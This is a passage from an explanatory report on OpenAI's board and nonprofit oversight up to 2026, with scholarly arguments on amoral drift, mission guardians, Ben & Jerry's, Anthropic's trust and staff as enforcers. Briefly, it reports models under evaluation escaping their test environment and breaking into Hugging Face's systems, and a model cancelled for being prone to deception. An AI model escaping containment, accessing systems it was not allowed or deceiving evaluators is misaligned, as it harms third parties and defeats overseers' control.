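| After the settlement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | The same three, with Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo |
| Late 2026 | Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince, Paul Christiano |

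The last row adds three 2026 appointments to the eight names in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. The total of eleven matches the count on the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. D'Angelo is the only director who has served throughout.

Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July, while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) gives 2027 as a possible date for the listing. Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain regards as a possible conflict of interest.

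Christiano's appointment in September, by contrast, gave the nonprofit a second director who serves only the nonprofit. This met the attorneys general's condition about six weeks before the deadline, but the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also govern the company they are supposed to oversee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

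The nonprofit is much richer than it was in 2023. In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, although new share issues may since have changed the percentage it owns. The nonprofit has hired staff to make grants, but the campaign found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

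The safety committee has nonetheless used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. This is the clearest known case of the nonprofit successfully restraining the business, though the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

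A harder test came that July, when OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity on 27 June but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its power to halt releases would not have helped, since the models were still being tested, but its remit also covers development.

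In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as OpenAI's own, and no public evidence shows that the committee ordered it.

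## What governance scholars and AI safety commentators concluded

Legal scholars disagree about what went wrong in November 2023. Some think the board was too weak, others that it was dangerously unaccountable, and still others that the staff were right to overrule it. AI safety commentators have argued more about whether a company can police itself.

### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

The case that the board was too weak starts from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift". They argue that public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, even when shareholders care about those commitments. For example, if a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting, one shareholder's decision hardly affects whether the bid succeeds, so few shareholders feel responsible for the pollution.

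A shareholder might gain $100 by selling her shares but be willing to pay $10,000 to prevent the damage. If her shares have a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the damage counts for only ten cents in her decision, so she sells. Directors who expect such takeover bids adopt the profitable policy first, to keep control. Many would adopt it anyway because they believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

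Hart and Zingales suggest several defences, including shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of them take power away from ordinary shareholders, as OpenAI had done. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. It kept shareholders out of its governance but gave large financial stakes to its staff and to Microsoft, who could cripple it by leaving.

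The chapter calls such people and firms superstakeholders. They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and the company cannot run without them. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Employees usually have a reason to resist risky strategies, since they could lose their jobs if the strategies fail, but OpenAI's engineers could easily find new ones.

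The chapter misstates how much the staff had gained. It describes a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $29 billion to $80 billion as an increase of "nearly 300%" in the value of employees' equity. The correct calculation is:

$$\frac{80}{29} \approx 2.76$$

The equity was therefore worth about 2.8 times as much as before, an increase of about 176 percent. That is still a strong motive, so the argument still holds after the correction.

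A bigger weakness is that the chapter infers motives from incentives. It admits that it "can only speculate" about whether the board misread its staff and Microsoft. It also leaves out part of Hart and Zingales's mechanism. A shareholder who sells to the polluter receives the money herself, whereas any gain from signing the employees' letter to the board would also have gone to colleagues who refused to sign.

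The chapter also underrates ordinary investors, whom it calls a "virtually nonexistent threat". Even investors without votes can refuse to fund the next round. Venture firms pressed for Altman's return in 2023, and SoftBank later used its money to press for a restructuring.

The chapter considers two remedies and doubts both:

- **Pay tied to safety:** employees would receive more shares if the company met safety goals over, say, three years. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that had itself drifted could manipulate the results. Some dangers might also appear decades later, and few recruits would wait that long to be paid.
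- **Debt tied to the mission:** the company could borrow and pay its staff in cash instead of equity. One kind of bond would need no repayment if the company met its social goals. Another would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute the existing owners. But too few investors would accept such terms to cover the cost of advanced AI.

It therefore concludes that people who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

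Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir are even more critical of directors appointed to serve the public. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, they call such directors' influence "largely symbolic" because they usually lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage. That is too strong for OpenAI in 2023, because its directors dismissed the chief executive and, although they lost the dispute, obtained an investigation and kept him off the board for several months.

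### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter accept that such directors may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They use the term "mission guardian" for a self-appointed director who is allowed to put the mission above investors. Investors cannot vote guardians out, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity, because that goal has no agreed measure. Guardians might therefore harm investors and set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

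They cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a precedent. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

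Boycotts of Unilever and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold its securities. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, although a company of that size can lose value for many other reasons. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, against the directors' wishes. A later owner imposed term limits that disqualified three directors, including the chair, and the other independent directors resigned. Former directors have challenged the changes in court.

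Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors and Altman stayed. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt either crisis would have happened if investors had been able to replace the directors.

Two cases are too few to establish how risky such boards are. Even if only one in four of these companies ever broke down this way, both companies in a random pair would do so about 6 percent of the time. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without a public rupture. The scholars say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians make society better off.

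It is also harder to tell whether the guardians hurt their own mission at OpenAI than at Ben & Jerry's, whose ice cream is still sold in Israel. OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, so safety researchers who continued their work elsewhere, such as Sutskever at his new company, Safe Superintelligence, did not necessarily set it back.

Neither board could carry out its decision because others held the practical power. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, and OpenAI's employees could leave. Stronger guardians might have cost investors even more, but they would have been better able to enforce their decisions. The setbacks to the two missions therefore suggest at least as strongly that guardians are too weak as that they are too unaccountable.

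Other companies have done well under self-appointed controllers, including Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, two of the best known. Fried and Reiter argue that these two examples should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because both companies' controllers need the business to make money.

| Company | Who controls or guards it | What the guardians pursue | Investors' power to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
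| Ben & Jerry's, from 2000 | Independent directors | A social mission and "brand integrity" | None intended |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | AGI that benefits all of humanity | None |
| Anthropic, as described in May 2026 | Trustees who elect most directors | A balance of public benefit, profit and other interests | An undisclosed supermajority can amend the trust |
| Hershey | Trustees of a charitable trust | Income for a school | None |
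| Novo Nordisk | A foundation's board | A stable business, medical research and charity | None |

The contrast is convincing, but needing income does not remove every conflict. At Hershey, the state blocked a sale of the trust's shares, and the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff concluded that blocking it reduced shareholder value. OpenAI has moved closer to the Hershey model since 2025, because its nonprofit now owns a large stake and makes grants. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this gives the directors a reason to sacrifice less profit.

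### Anthropic's "kill switch"

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and gave it a different safeguard. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. According to Fried and Reiter, a supermajority of investors can amend the trust without the trustees' consent and so, presumably, dismiss them. The required supermajority is secret and rises over time. Fried and Reiter expect this "kill switch" to deter trustees from acting unreasonably, but also to make them more likely to do too little for the mission.

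Documents from October 2026 suggest that investors may no longer deserve the most attention. Early that month, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that nothing in the company's charter let shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to lie in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a stock market listing, keeps the trust's right to elect most of the board. It also creates a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and a class of stock that lets employees vote on limited matters. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

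Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the filing in detail and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, they also threaten the guardians' independence, perhaps more than outside investors do. Anthropic would have given its superstakeholders a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023.

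Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried had worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to a dispute their paper covers, which is a reason for some caution about its argument. They also thank Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board as part of the settlement, for his comments. But they thank Jill Horwitz too, who has defended the nonprofit's control, so they had comments from both sides.

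### The staff as enforcers of the mission

In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), Hwang and Lund ask why so many businesses controlled by nonprofits thrive without shareholders to watch over their managers. They argue that a sincere purpose can partly replace shareholder oversight because it directs managers, motivates employees and gives them a reason to intervene when leaders stray. Their evidence includes a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which linked a clear and authentic purpose to better financial performance.

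Some commentators argue that little more than "bruised egos" justified Altman's removal. They say Sutskever resented a colleague's promotion and the board felt excluded after Altman met investors in the Middle East. In their view, the employees, some of whom had turned down better-paid jobs to work on the mission, then corrected the directors' mistake.

Hwang and Lund contrast this with Amazon, where more than 450 employees asked the company in 2018 to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and it refused. They infer that staff can enforce an organization's purpose more easily where shareholders have less influence.

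This theory fits OpenAI poorly. Hwang and Lund themselves argue that a purpose motivates people best when they believe the profits serve it, and that paying managers for stock performance may weaken the effect. OpenAI's employees owned equity in the commercial subsidiary and were about to sell some of it at a high price. Unlike Amazon's employees, who had asked their employer to give up revenue, they wanted the return of a chief executive who had made their shares valuable. Their revolt therefore cannot show whether staff would defend a mission at their own expense.

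The later testimony also weakens the claim about wounded pride. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and Toner, McCauley and Murati all described problems with his honesty. The employees had not seen Sutskever's memo when they signed, so they could judge how badly the board had handled the removal but not whether its reasons were sound. Hwang and Lund accept that pressure from employees can harm an organization. Whether it did here depends largely on whether Altman had misled his directors.

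The nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz treat the nonprofit's control of the business as a legal duty that the board could not give up to please investors or employees. On this view, the directors could learn from the staff's near-unanimity how damaging their decision would be, but it did not release them from their duty to the mission. Fried and Reiter largely agree about the law, since they think OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required self-appointed guardians, but disagree with the other three about whether that arrangement is wise. The duty also did not settle whether dismissing Altman was a good way to fulfil it.

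### What the AI safety commentators made of it

Mowshowitz published *The Battle of the Board* as the crisis ended in November 2023. He described the crisis as a fight for control of the board and thought Altman had started it by moving against Toner. He sympathized with the directors but thought they had botched their communications. Like Hwang and Lund, he saw a struggle between individuals, but he put more of the blame on Altman. McCauley's later testimony that Altman misled a director about Toner supports part of his account.

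If Mowshowitz is right, Altman's removal might have lasted if the board had explained it better, and the nonprofit structure was less hopeless than the Harvard chapter suggests. But the directors could not have published their case without exposing Murati.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, concluded, more bleakly, that the board could not in fact fire its chief executive. It did fire Altman, but it could not keep him from returning. Ord's conclusion is close to the Harvard chapter's, and it undercuts Altman's June 2023 assurance that the board's power to fire him was an important safeguard.

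Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, thought the board was wrong. Writing in The Information during the crisis, he blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and warned that the board could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. He shared Fried and Reiter's concern about directors who gamble with other people's money, which in this case included his own. But his explanation does not account for Sutskever, whose vote the outside directors needed and who disagreed with Toner about both her paper and the proposed merger with Anthropic.

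Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI could govern itself, but had concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called for government regulation, as the Harvard chapter later did. Their experience makes the conclusion more credible, but the conclusion also suits them, because their own mistakes in November 2023 matter less if the structure was bound to fail.

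Not For Private Gain, an open letter published in April 2025, still defended the nonprofit's control and urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending it. The signatories argued that the existing structure legally put the mission ahead of profit and let public officials enforce it, and that the planned company would weaken or lose these protections. According to the Associated Press, they included Oliver Hart, the economist whose theory underlies the claim that the board was too weak. His support for keeping the nonprofit in charge is consistent with his own list of defences against amoral drift.

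The letter relied on the attorneys general. Fried and Reiter fear that these officials may lack "the will, the means or the political clout" to police OpenAI's mission, but within weeks of the letter the two offices had helped bring about OpenAI's retreat.
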